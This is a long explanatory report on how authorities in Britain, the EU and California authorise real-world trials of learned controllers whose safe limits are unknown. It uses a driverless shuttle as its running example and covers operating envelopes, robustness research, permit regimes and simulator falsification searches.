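# Authorising tests of learned controllers whose safe operating limits are unknown

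## Why a learned controller's safe limits may be unknown

A controller is the part of a system that turns measurements into actions, such as steering, braking or sending commands to a computer network. A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data or simulated experience rather than from rules written by engineers. Developers build learned controllers for road vehicles, aircraft, robots, industrial plants and software agents. Eventually they want to run a trial, which is a test, under limits set in advance, in which the controller's actions have real effects. The operator is the organisation that runs the trial and is responsible for it, and the authority is the body that can approve, restrict, suspend or refuse it.

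Both would like to know beforehand where the controller stops being safe. Often nobody can tell them, partly because of how training works and partly because of what finding the limit would require.

Suppose a town has a small shuttle bus with a learned controller. The bus has a top speed of 25 km/h and a 4 km route. The developers trained the controller mostly on daytime driving in dry weather. The operator now asks to test the bus among pedestrians.

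### Where a controller works, and where someone says it works

The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which the controlled system in fact stays safe. Its edge is the *failure boundary*, beyond which the controller's actions lead to harm or loss of control. Both exist whether or not anyone has measured them. They can be described by a function h of the system's state x that is positive where the system is safe and negative where it is not, so the boundary is the set of points where h(x) = 0. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on AI-run laboratories, defines its safe region this way, with a separate function for each limit on temperature, pressure or collisions. A state is safe only if none of the functions is negative. Laboratory engineers know many of those limits and can write the functions down, but nobody has the formula for the shuttle among pedestrians.

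The *validity domain* is the set of conditions for which there is evidence that the controller works as claimed. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the developer declares that the system is meant to work. The second term comes from road vehicles, and *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives weather, geography and time of day as typical restrictions. Experts usually write the declaration early in development, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that it remains an approximation. Some ranges, such as a car's speed, are easy to state. Relations between parameters are harder, and the same researchers call those that depend on something like weather "almost impossible to define beforehand". The declaration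 is also specific to one vehicle and, according to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024), changes whenever the sensors or the design change.

The shuttle's operating conditions can be drawn on a chart where each point is one combination of light and water on the road. Light runs from noon on the left through low sun and dusk to night on the right, and water increases from bottom to top. If the operator declares that the shuttle can run at all hours in anything up to steady rain, the operational design domain is a wide rectangle. The validity domain, which is the area covered by evidence, is a much smaller oval in the lower left. The operating envelope is an irregular region that nobody can see. It covers most of the oval, spreads some way into the rain and stops short of night. At one point it extends above the rectangle, because the controller can cope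 with heavy rain at noon. It also has a hole inside the oval, where late sun shines straight into the camera at one bend and the controller misses people. The failure boundary is the outer edge of the envelope plus the edge of the hole.

The operator has therefore declared a far wider safe range than its evidence supports. Some of that evidence is misleading, because test drives passed on either side of the hole and everyone assumed they covered the space between.

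*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) has a similar figure, which shows the region the model has learned where the earlier one shows the evidence. In its example of a traffic-sign detector for a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the declared domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings developers chose. Where the vehicle is deployed, it may also meet conditions outside the declared domain. BSI (2023) calls the full set of conditions it may meet there the target operational domain.

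### Why training does not show the boundary

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs on the training examples are close to the right ones. Between those examples, the output is whatever the adjusted model happens to compute. People usually call this interpolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used a strict definition, under which a new input counts as interpolation only if it is some weighted average of the training inputs. They found that this almost never happens in data with more than 100 dimensions, and a camera image has far more. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test inputs do meet this definition when it is applied to their representations in the network's last internal layer. He also found that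 closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than the weighted-average test did. But closeness is a matter of degree, so it can show that the shuttle is far from anything in its data without showing the point at which driving becomes dangerous.

There are too many possible conditions to test them all. The University of York's guidance *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios, using test data separate from the training data. If only ten factors for the shuttle (light, rain, speed, the number of people nearby and so on) are each split into ten levels, there are ten billion combinations. At one test a minute, testing them all would take about 19,000 years. Testers therefore have to test a sample and assume that the controller behaves similarly under nearby untested conditions.

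That assumption often fails. Training checks the controller's output at the examples and puts no firm limit on how steeply it may change between them. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot-arm controllers in 93,800 simulated attempts at everyday tasks, most of them with one disturbance added, such as blur, a delayed command or a misleading extra instruction. The controllers succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed attempts, but averaged only 40 to 63 per cent with disturbances. Some of the failures were abrupt. One controller kept 60.5 per cent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6 per cent under medium blur and 2.2 per cent under strong blur, while another stayed near 68 per cent at all three strengths. Even the mildest form of a distracting instruction reduced two controllers' success rates to almost zero.

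Anyone who had tested only the undisturbed tasks would have had no way to predict which controller would do what. Two of the seven had the same 95 per cent score there and ended up nearly 8 points apart. Chen and colleagues also applied one disturbance at a time. Their 22 disturbances at three strengths make 66 settings, while pairs of disturbances would make 2,079. (They measured completed tasks and not harm, so the points of collapse are not failure boundaries in the strict sense.)

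Ordinary changes can be enough to make a learned controller fail. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another test of robot arms, the controllers were most vulnerable to a moved camera or a different starting position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites its results as showing that success fell from over 90 per cent to below 30 per cent under camera changes. The closest evidence to the shuttle comes from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which compared seven learned driving models on pairs of simulated routes with the same place and traffic but one changed feature. Success rates fell by 22.8 per cent on average. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, one model detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed. When the obstacle was a wall, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero. One of those four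 had a laser scanner, which should not be fooled by a picture because it measures distance.

The remaining reason is specific to control. Unlike an image classifier's mistake, a controller's mistake changes its next input. If the shuttle steers a little closer to the kerb than the drivers in its data ever did, the camera view is slightly unfamiliar, so the next steering command is slightly worse and takes the shuttle further from the positions in its data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the controller's own actions lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get away from it. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports the same problem in robot arms, where imitation-trained controllers could not recover after a single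 wrong action because their data seldom contained recoveries.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a seemingly easy case, in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. It proves that in some such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. The expert for each system would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the recorded behaviour destabilises one of them. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation that grows by 5 per cent a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second.

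Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path limit the growth of a controller's errors. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, controllers that committed to several actions at a time or drew their actions from a richer probability distribution also limited it. Many current robot controllers do one or both. If the system itself may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids the problem in every case. Training in a simulator exposes a controller to the consequences of its own errors, but only to those that the simulator reproduces. With either kind of training, a low error on recorded driving is weak evidence of how the controller will drive.

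### What a classical controller offers

For an older family of controllers, engineers can use a model of the machine to calculate in advance how much error a design will tolerate. A linear model has the form ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state (such as the deviation from the intended path), u is the control action, and A and B are fixed tables of numbers. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) defines two measures of this tolerance. The gain margin is the smallest change in feedback strength that makes the system unstable, and the phase margin is the smallest lag that does so.

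The best-known guarantee is for the linear quadratic regulator, the controller that minimises a weighted sum of deviation and effort over time. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) states that it stays stable if the actuators deliver more than half of the commanded action, or if the lag stays below 60 degrees of a cycle. A case with one variable shows where the half comes from. Let ẋ = ax + bu with a > 0, so the machine drifts off without control. The optimal action is u = −Kx, where bK = a + √(a² + b²q/r) and q and r are the weights on deviation and effort. If the actuator delivers k times the command, then ẋ = (a − kbK)x, and the deviation dies away whenever k > a/(bK). Since bK is at least 2a, any k above one half is enough, and we can derive this without driving a real machine to instability.

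A network that turns camera images into steering cannot be analysed with such a short calculation, and the model would have to include everything that might appear in front of the camera. Control engineers have traditionally shown that a system is safe by proving that it stays within a known safe set if it starts there. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes learned components as a challenge to this approach because they are difficult to verify formally.

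The classical calculation fails too. It holds for the model, and the real machine may differ. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) derives the same margins, one half and 60 degrees, for an aircraft control design, but does not compute them for the fuller model that includes the side forces. The guarantee also no longer holds when the controller has to estimate the state from partial, noisy measurements. In a famous example from the control theorist John Doyle, which *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through numerically, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the strength of the feedback rises by 0.07 per cent. Learning the controller from data does not solve this problem. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the excess cost of any method that learns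 such a controller from recorded data, and shows that some of these fragile systems need a great deal of data.

Even so, the classical engineer finds Doyle's problem on paper, before anything moves. Stability is only part of safety. A shuttle can follow its path with excellent stability margins and still hit someone standing in the way.

### The authority's problem

An authority that has to decide about the shuttle cannot ask for a figure like the gain margin, so it asks for tests. Each successful test gives one point on the safe side of the failure boundary. Even many such points don't show whether the boundary is just past them or far away, so locating it also requires tests that fail. Chen and colleagues found how much blur ruins a controller by running it past that point, with 200 attempts at each blur strength. If the shuttle were tested this way on a street, some of the failures would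 be collisions.

Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too dangerous to collect, so knowledge tends to be thinnest where the harm would be worst. Failures in simulation hurt nobody, and Gerstenecker and colleagues defend simulation partly because large-scale real tests of dangerous situations are often infeasible. They do not argue that their results transfer directly to real roads.

The authority needs good reason to believe that some smaller region lies well inside the boundary, but it does not need to know the whole boundary. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises that an operator that cannot show sufficient safety within the declared conditions may have to restrict them further. The shuttle, for example, could be limited to dry daylight. The request would then match the evidence much more closely, but the hole at the sunny bend would remain, because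 nobody knows it is there.

### Two things called a sandbox

People often propose a "sandbox" for cases like this. One of the word's two meanings is a *regulatory sandbox*, a time-limited legal arrangement for testing something new under an authority's supervision. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*, the developer and the authority agree on a plan covering objectives, conditions, timeframe and method, and the authority later provides an exit report on the results. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to give each member state an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one such sandbox for AI running. The legal definition, which the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reproduces, allows testing "where appropriate in real-world conditions".

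An *isolated test environment* is a technical setup meant to keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside the test. For the shuttle it would be a fenced track, and for a software agent a set of computers with no route to outside networks. Either kind of sandbox can exist without the other. A shuttle on a public street under an agreed plan has legal supervision but no isolation, while one on a fenced track is isolated, perhaps with no authority involved. A controller described as "in a sandbox" may therefore still be able to affect people outside the test.

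### What is known about the shuttle

Before any trial, the operator can put a fair amount in front of the authority:

- The route is fixed and only 4 km long, so someone can walk it and list every crossing, bend and bus stop.
- The shuttle never exceeds 25 km/h, or about 7 metres a second. That caps both its braking distance and the force of a collision.
- Engineers can measure the brakes on dry and wet ground with a person at the controls.
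- The training data are mostly dry daytime driving, and the developers can count how much of anything else they contain.

The unknowns mostly concern the controller:

- Nobody knows how it behaves after dark or in rain, still less in both together.
- Within dry daylight, there may be holes that the test drives missed.
- It may or may not recover once it has drifted somewhere its data never went.
- A pedestrian with an umbrella, a costume or a large box may change its output a little, or completely.
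- People may act differently around a bus with no driver. Some will step out to see whether it stops, and recordings of ordinary driving contain little of that. They will also be carrying a risk that the operator accepted and they did not.

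## Who can authorise a trial and what a permit decides

Whether the shuttle's operator needs a permit, and from whom, depends on the country. In California, the operator applies to the state's motor vehicle department. In Britain, the trial could start on a public road without a permit if someone stayed ready to take over the driving. A similar controller in a British military aircraft would need approval from a board of test specialists, and one in a civil aircraft in the European Union might need documents from two or three bodies.

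Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for conventional machines. The rules determine who may run a trial, within what limits, and who is responsible for it. They differ much more in what anyone must know about the controller beforehand, and none of the permits is a finding that the controller is safe.

### British military aviation

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates test flying through *RA 2370*, which it rewrote in May 2026 as Issue 6. The regulation covers flights, taxiing, ground runs and simulator sessions that produce evidence for an aircraft's safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that the aircraft is acceptably safe to operate. It also covers activity whose risk to life is greater than in established use or is "insufficiently characterised".

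Those last two words bring in most learned controllers, because the regulation applies whenever nobody knows how dangerous a flight is. An organisation cannot avoid the process by calling the flight a demonstration or a proof of concept, because the regulation applies based on the nature of the activity.

The MAA first endorses an aviation duty holder or accountable manager, a senior person who is accountable for the risk to life. That person then sets up an approval board to approve or reject each trial on their behalf. Depending on the trial, the board's members come from test flying, airworthiness, flight operations and the organisation that designed the aircraft. They review the trial before detailed planning starts and agree on its hazards and who owns the risk. They must also check that the trial's design can produce evidence of the right kind and quality.

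The MAA therefore does not normally decide on individual trials, and the board that does decide acts for the person responsible for the flying. The system relies on expertise more than on independence. How much expertise it demands depends on which of five categories the board accepts for the trial:

- Category 1 (developmental) is for flights that widen the flight envelope or extend the aircraft's limits. It includes first flights and changes to the flying controls.
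- Category 2 (flight safety-critical) is for systems such as navigation or collision avoidance on a production-standard aircraft.
- Category 3 (production) is for checks on newly built aircraft.
- Category 4 (not flight safety-critical) is for things like cabin fittings and mission software.
- Category 5 (operational) is for tactics and effectiveness, normally within existing limits.

A learned flight controller would probably fall into Category 1 even if the aircraft flew no higher or faster than before, because that category includes flying control systems and novel designs. In a crewed aircraft, the board and the crew would then each need a member with a top-level test pilot or flight test engineer qualification, and the trial supervisor would need one too. For a mid-sized drone, the board needs only one member who has completed a course in testing drone systems.

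The category gives little information about the limits that matter for such a controller. Test pilots usually describe a flight envelope by speed, height and load. A chart of those variables would not show the gap in the shuttle's operating envelope, where low sun blinds the camera at one bend. An aircraft could stay in the middle of its flight envelope for the whole trial while its learned controller operated well outside its validity domain.

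RA 2370 has a separate track for experimentation, meant for trying out ideas quickly. An activity qualifies only if nobody intends, or could reasonably expect, its results to support a safety argument. The board picks the nearest of the five categories and adds an X. The organisation still has to plan the flights and assess the risk, but the rules on data and qualifications are lighter. Every written output must be marked as exploratory and not evidence. If someone later wants to use the results as evidence, or the risk changes materially, the activity moves into the full category.

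The regulation keeps weak data out of safety cases, but it doesn't address training the next version of a learned controller on recordings from the experimental flights, which developers would naturally do. It seems reasonable that the recordings would then shape the controller while the evidence for its safety had to come from other flights.

Under the regulation, duty holders choosing a category should also consider that the greatest risk to life may come from how people later use a trial's results, rather than from the trial. Suppose the shuttle runs for a month among pedestrians, never meets the low sun at the bend, and the operator reports that it is safe in dry daylight. If the town then buys 50 shuttles and runs them for ten years, the mistaken report exposes people to 6,000 bus-months of driving. The trial exposed them to only one, so a board that considered only the trial's own danger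 would have missed nearly all of the risk.

Different rules apply to the smallest drones. An organisation that regularly tests them applies to the MAA for a standing clearance, and can then run trials within its terms without seeking approval for each one. The clearance has no categories, but the MAA treats autonomous operation as an elevated risk, alongside weapons and complex swarms, and expects stronger justification and closer contact from anyone who wants a clearance that covers it.

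RA 2370 does not specify who can stop a trial that is under way. The trial supervisor must ensure that the team follows the board's directions, and a duty holder who can approve flying can presumably also end it. If a controller may fail in unfamiliar ways, the approval board would be wise to write down who can stop the trial and what signs would justify stopping it.

### Civil aviation in the European Union

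The EU has no special permit for aviation experiments. In July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance on how to combine existing approvals. Mickler (2026), in *Guidance on Innovation Testing Frameworks for Higher Airspace and Emerging Aviation Operations*, calls such a combination an innovation testing framework, which is supervised, limited in time and confined to set boundaries. EASA had originally agreed with the European Commission to write guidance on regulatory sandboxes, but the proposal to add sandboxes to the EU's main aviation law was still pending, so the guidance creates no new powers.

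A trial under the guidance has six phases. In the first, the operator applies and defines the project. The second covers the risk assessment, simulations and preparatory tests, and the third is authorisation. In the fourth, called establishment, the participants set up communication and monitoring and check that everything is ready. They run the trial in the fifth phase, and in the sixth they evaluate it and decide how to leave the framework.

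One of the two usual forms of authorisation is a permit to fly, which is for an aircraft that falls under the EU's certification rules but does not meet them, or no longer does. The permit requires approved flight conditions, which typically set the aircraft's configuration, the purpose of the flights, the limits on height, speed, area and weather, and the crew experience required. EASA approves these conditions for aircraft whose design it oversees, and the national authority where the aircraft is registered issues the permit. Some design organisations can approve the conditions themselves, and a few can also issue the permit.

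Many drones instead fly under an operational authorisation from the national authority. The operator supports its application with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which covers the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. Here too, an operator with the right certificate can authorise its own flights within the privileges that certificate grants.

In both military and civil aviation, an organisation that an authority has vetted can sometimes approve its own trials. That makes sense where experience carries over from one aircraft to the next, but less of it may carry over to a learned controller. A team with twenty years of safe test flights will know a great deal about stalls and structural loads but may know very little about how a neural network responds to glare.

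Mickler's guidance is inconsistent on whether an operator may need both a permit to fly and a SORA-based authorisation. In one place, he describes them as alternatives, so an operator with one does not need the other. Later, he writes that a permit to fly for a research drone does not settle whether the operator also needs an operational authorisation. Anyone planning such a trial should ask the national authority early whether they need both.

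To get a permit to fly, the applicant has to demonstrate an adequate level of safety for the intended flights. Mickler expects experimental activities in general to be as safe as other aviation. A developer would probably struggle to show this from the record of a controller that has barely flown, but can point to where the trial takes place instead. If a drone flies over empty sea in airspace reserved for the trial, even a complete failure of the controller will probably destroy only the drone. The authority can then relax these restrictions in stages as evidence comes in. Mickler adds that reserved airspace may not deal with every scenario. The drone could fly out of it, for example.

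Mickler thinks SORA can normally deal with autonomy, so autonomy alone is not a reason to set up one of these frameworks. In Mickler's view, a framework is more useful when a trial needs several approvals, crosses borders or has to gather evidence step by step to support the assumptions in the risk assessment. Learned controllers would often meet that last condition.

National authorities supervise the trial and can change its conditions, suspend it or end it. Other EU countries don't automatically have to accept a permit to fly, so each country on a cross-border route can add its own limits. The organisation that manages the airspace also takes part, but Mickler states that this does not make it responsible for validating the system being tested.

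### Road vehicles

In the United States, the states decide who may test an automated vehicle on their roads. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Covington's *California New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that 200,000 of the total one million miles for heavy vehicles must be driven in California.

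Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a lower requirement of 10,000 miles a stage for low-speed vehicles, but the shuttle may be too slow to qualify. A January draft of the rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines a low-speed vehicle as one that can exceed 20 miles an hour but not 25. The shuttle's top speed is 25 km/h, or about 15.5 miles an hour. Unless the final definition is different, the shuttle would need 50,000 miles with a driver, which is about 20,000 trips along its 4 km route and more than 3,200 hours of driving even at top speed.

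All those trips would cover the same few streets, and the total does not show how many were in rain or after dark. The safety case has to provide the missing evidence. The January draft describes it as a structured argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence on several subjects, including "artificial intelligence safety". Sidley notes that manufacturers must submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and that the department may consult outside experts on it. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by Covington's lawyers, manufacturers must also show that they could pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond.

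The manufacturer holds the permit. In the draft, "manufacturer" includes any company that fits an automated driving system to someone else's vehicle. A town that only runs the shuttle would not be the applicant. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle if they are not charged, but a paid service also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Some later changes require a modified permit. Covington counts seven kinds, from a new level of automation to new days of operation.

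California also has the most detailed powers to intervene. The department could already suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. It can now also limit the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. This lets it respond without suspending the permit when a problem appears only under some conditions, as is likely with a learned controller. Local emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

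The federal government does not issue a general permit for such trials. It sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a defect and order a recall, and a manufacturer may need an exemption for a vehicle that lacks required equipment. A conventional bus with an added learned controller could meet all the equipment standards without any federal official reviewing how it drives.

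#### Britain

Britain requires less before a trial if a human supervises it. The government's code of practice on trialling automated vehicles is guidance, not a licensing scheme, and no authority has to examine the controller first. An organisation can test on public roads if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured, and a driver or safety operator, inside or outside it, is ready and able to take control. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether that person can react in time.

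Trials that carry passengers involve more authorities. An insurance-law article on Mondaq describes a London pilot that offers journeys through Uber in cars with driving software from the company Wayve. Transport for London (TfL) has licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs, and has kept the fleet small. A qualified driver must stay behind the wheel and remains legally responsible.

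Removing the driver would require a different permission. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants permits for automated passenger services, and TfL must consent to those in London. Members of the London Assembly have raised concerns about this split. It gives a local body a say over risks on its own streets, but the DVSA and TfL could each assume that the other has examined the controller, and someone who wants a service stopped may not know whom to call.

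Britain has not finished defining how safe a self-driving vehicle must be. The government's draft standard is the driving of a "careful and competent" human, with ten principles based on observable behaviour. Parliament still has to approve the final version. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports this choice and the absence of numerical targets, although techUK represents technology companies that would have to meet any such targets. An assessor can apply a standard based on observable driving without understanding a learned controller's internal workings, but can judge only the situations that someone has observed.

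#### Type approval in the EU

EU countries have their own rules for road tests, which Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* describes as a patchwork. The EU has common rules for the later step, type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design for the market. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses Regulation 2022/1426, the first European type-approval framework for automated driving systems. Eriksson finds that regulators have responded to opaque systems by limiting where they may drive, testing the whole vehicle in scenarios instead of inspecting its components, and relying more on road tests and on surveillance after sale.

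Eriksson argues that this last change removes the boundary between testing and deployment. How the vehicle behaves remains uncertain after approval, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the vehicle is in use. He thinks the public have become subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding.

This argument is about who carries the uncertainty, so it would hold even if the approved vehicles turned out to be safer than human drivers. Authorities watch ordinary cars after sale too, but mostly for faults in a design whose behaviour engineers understand. With a learned controller, they may still be finding out what the design does. A trial permit normally comes with a purpose, limits and an end date. If authorities learn much of what the controller does after type approval, they do so without those terms, and the shuttle's operator might reasonably wonder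 why its one bus needs a test plan when an approved fleet does not.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its own rules for testing high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. Articles 57 and 58 allow a developer to test within a regulatory sandbox, where the authority can suspend the test if a significant risk cannot be controlled. Articles 60 and 61 allow testing outside a sandbox.

Under Article 60, the company developing the system sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned, which enforces product rules there. If the authority has not replied within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Where national law does not recognise tacit approval, the company has to wait for explicit authorisation. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

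Tacit approval is a poor fit for a controller whose limits are unknown. A plan to test one takes longer to assess than most, so an authority with few specialists is more likely to run out of time on the applications that need its attention. A company could then hold a valid approval for a plan that nobody had finished reading. That risk may be tolerable for a system that sorts job applications, since tacit approval also protects developers from slow officials.

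As first adopted, Article 60 covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller that keeps the pressure in a gas network within safe limits could qualify. The shuttle could not, because the Act leaves vehicles and civil aircraft largely to their own sectors' laws. The Act does not apply to military systems, and it has no permit designed for tests of general software agents.

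The Commission's proposal for the 2026 Omnibus, which led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended Article 60 to AI in more regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. It also provided for voluntary agreements between the Commission and member states on testing AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. Parliament and the member states amended the proposal before adopting it, so a developer needs to check the final regulation for the exact scope.

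Even a controller that qualifies must meet Article 60's requirement that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. Lawmakers seem to have written this condition with other systems in mind. An official can reverse a refused loan, but an engineer who overrides a command to open a valve cannot put back the gas that has already escaped. For a controller, the condition makes sense only if someone or something can intervene before the harm occurs, and the plan would have to show how long intervening takes.

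Qualified people must also oversee the test, and participants must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test until it can. The authority can inspect the test without warning, demand changes or end it.

### Examining a proposal without a trial

Britain's nuclear regulators ran a "sandbox" that involved no trial. In ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency worked with industry for eight months on two proposed uses of AI. One would help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. The other would control or supervise a robot handling highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox.

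A contractor, Adelard, wrote parts of a mock safety, security and environment case for the proposals. Regulators, plant operators and AI specialists then looked for its weak points in a workshop and examined four topics in detail for each proposal. Groups of about 15 people worked best.

The participants did not think anyone could currently put a reliability figure on an AI component, and they doubted that testing alone would provide enough evidence for one. Where a failure would have serious consequences, they suggested assuming that the component will fail. If p is the probability that the controller fails and q is the probability that everything around it then fails to prevent harm, the probability of harm from this cause is p × q. Since p is unknown, the analysis sets it to 1, and the case for safety depends entirely on q.

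For the glovebox, this led to a design change. The robot would work inside a containment strong enough to withstand any force its arm might exert in a fault. Engineers can calculate that force from the motors and test the wall against it without knowing anything about the controller. The participants also recommended locking the algorithm so that it could not keep learning in operation, and introducing AI in stages, for instance as an adviser before it makes decisions itself.

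The same reasoning is less reassuring for the shuttle. If its controller is certain to miss a pedestrian at some point, no steel wall will protect that person. The operator would have to show that at least one of a lower speed, a fence, an independent emergency brake or a human who brakes in time would protect pedestrians when the controller fails. That is still much easier to study than the controller's behaviour in every combination of light, rain and pedestrians.

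The exercise exposed nobody to risk and could reject a weak proposal cheaply. The Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years, told the nuclear regulators to expect many applications to fail. But workshops produce no new data on how a controller behaves. Participants could list only the failures they thought of, so they would have missed the shuttle's trouble with low sun unless someone had suggested it. ONR and the Environment Agency stress that the findings are not formal regulatory positions, so an operator cannot present them as permission.

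### The regimes compared

The last column gives the main gap in each regime for a learned controller whose safe limits are unknown.

| Regime | Who applies and who decides | What the applicant must show | Limits on the trial | Who can stop it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British military aviation | The MAA endorses a duty holder or accountable manager, whose approval board decides on each trial | Acceptable hazards, clear ownership of the risk, a qualified team and a design that can produce sound evidence | Set by the board; small drones have a standing clearance | RA 2370 names nobody | Flight limits may not describe the conditions in which the controller fails |
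| EU civil aviation | The operator or designer applies; EASA, national authorities and some approved organisations decide | Adequate safety for the intended flights, or a SORA | Configuration, area, height, speed, weather and purpose | The national authority | The guidance is non-binding and unclear on when an operator needs both approvals |
| California roads | The manufacturer applies to the DMV | Test miles, a safety case and the means to pay damages | Separate permits with and without a driver | The DMV; emergency officials can clear an area | Mileage totals do not show which conditions the tests covered |
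| US federal road rules | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Compliance with vehicle standards | None specific to most trials | The federal safety agency, through recalls | No federal approval of the controller before a trial |
| British roads | No permit with a safety driver or operator; DVSA permits passenger services and TfL consents in London | A roadworthy, insured vehicle and a person ready to take over; more for a passenger permit | Depends on the licence or permit | Police, or the body that issued the licence or permit | Nobody has to examine the controller before a supervised trial |
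| EU AI Act, Article 60 | The developer applies to the market surveillance authority | A testing plan, oversight and reversible decisions | Six months, plus six on notice | The developer or the authority | Silence can count as approval, and the original scope leaves out vehicles and aircraft |
| British nuclear sandbox | Industry proposes uses; regulators discuss them but grant no permission | A mock safety, security and environment case | No live trial | Not applicable | No new evidence on how the controller behaves |

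## Looking for failures before anyone is exposed

A workshop like the one the nuclear regulators held can find only the failures that its participants think of. A simulator, which computes how the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings respond to each command, can reveal others. A controller can crash in a simulator thousands of times without hurting anyone, so the shuttle's operator would want to do most of its searching there. How much the authority can conclude from the results depends on how the operator searched and how closely the simulator matches real streets.

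### Searching for the boundary

A search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. The function h, which is positive where the system is safe, can supply one. The safety margin of a run is the lowest value that h reaches at any time t during the run:

m = min over t of h(xₜ)

The run fails if the margin m is negative. For the shuttle, h could be the distance in metres to the nearest person, minus 0.5. If the closest the shuttle comes to anyone is 2 metres, m is 1.5. If it passes someone at 0.3 metres, m is −0.2, and the run counts as a failure even though the shuttle touched nobody.

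*Falsification* is the search for a run with a negative margin. It treats the simulator as a function that takes a list of conditions w and returns a margin m(w), and it tries to make that margin as small as possible:

1. Engineers choose the conditions to vary, such as the height of the sun, the water on the road and the moment a pedestrian steps out, and set a range for each.
2. They run the simulator at some random settings and record the margins.
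3. An optimisation algorithm uses these results to propose settings where the margin is likely to be lower.
4. The engineers run those settings too, and repeat the process until a margin turns negative or the computing budget runs out.

Once the search has found one safe setting and one failing setting, it can narrow down the failure boundary between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint. If the shuttle operates safely with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon and fails with it at 5 degrees, seven more runs narrow the gap to about a tenth of a degree. But this locates only one point on the boundary, for one bend, one pedestrian and a dry road.

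Falsification works best when the margin falls gradually, but learned controllers often fail abruptly, as Chen and colleagues found with some of the robot-arm controllers they tested. The shuttle might stop two metres short of every pedestrian it detects but not brake at all for one it misses. The margin would then be the same almost everywhere and drop suddenly in one small region, with no gradual decline to guide the algorithm there. Engineers can restart the search from many random settings, or score something that changes earlier, such as the detector's confidence that a person is ahead.

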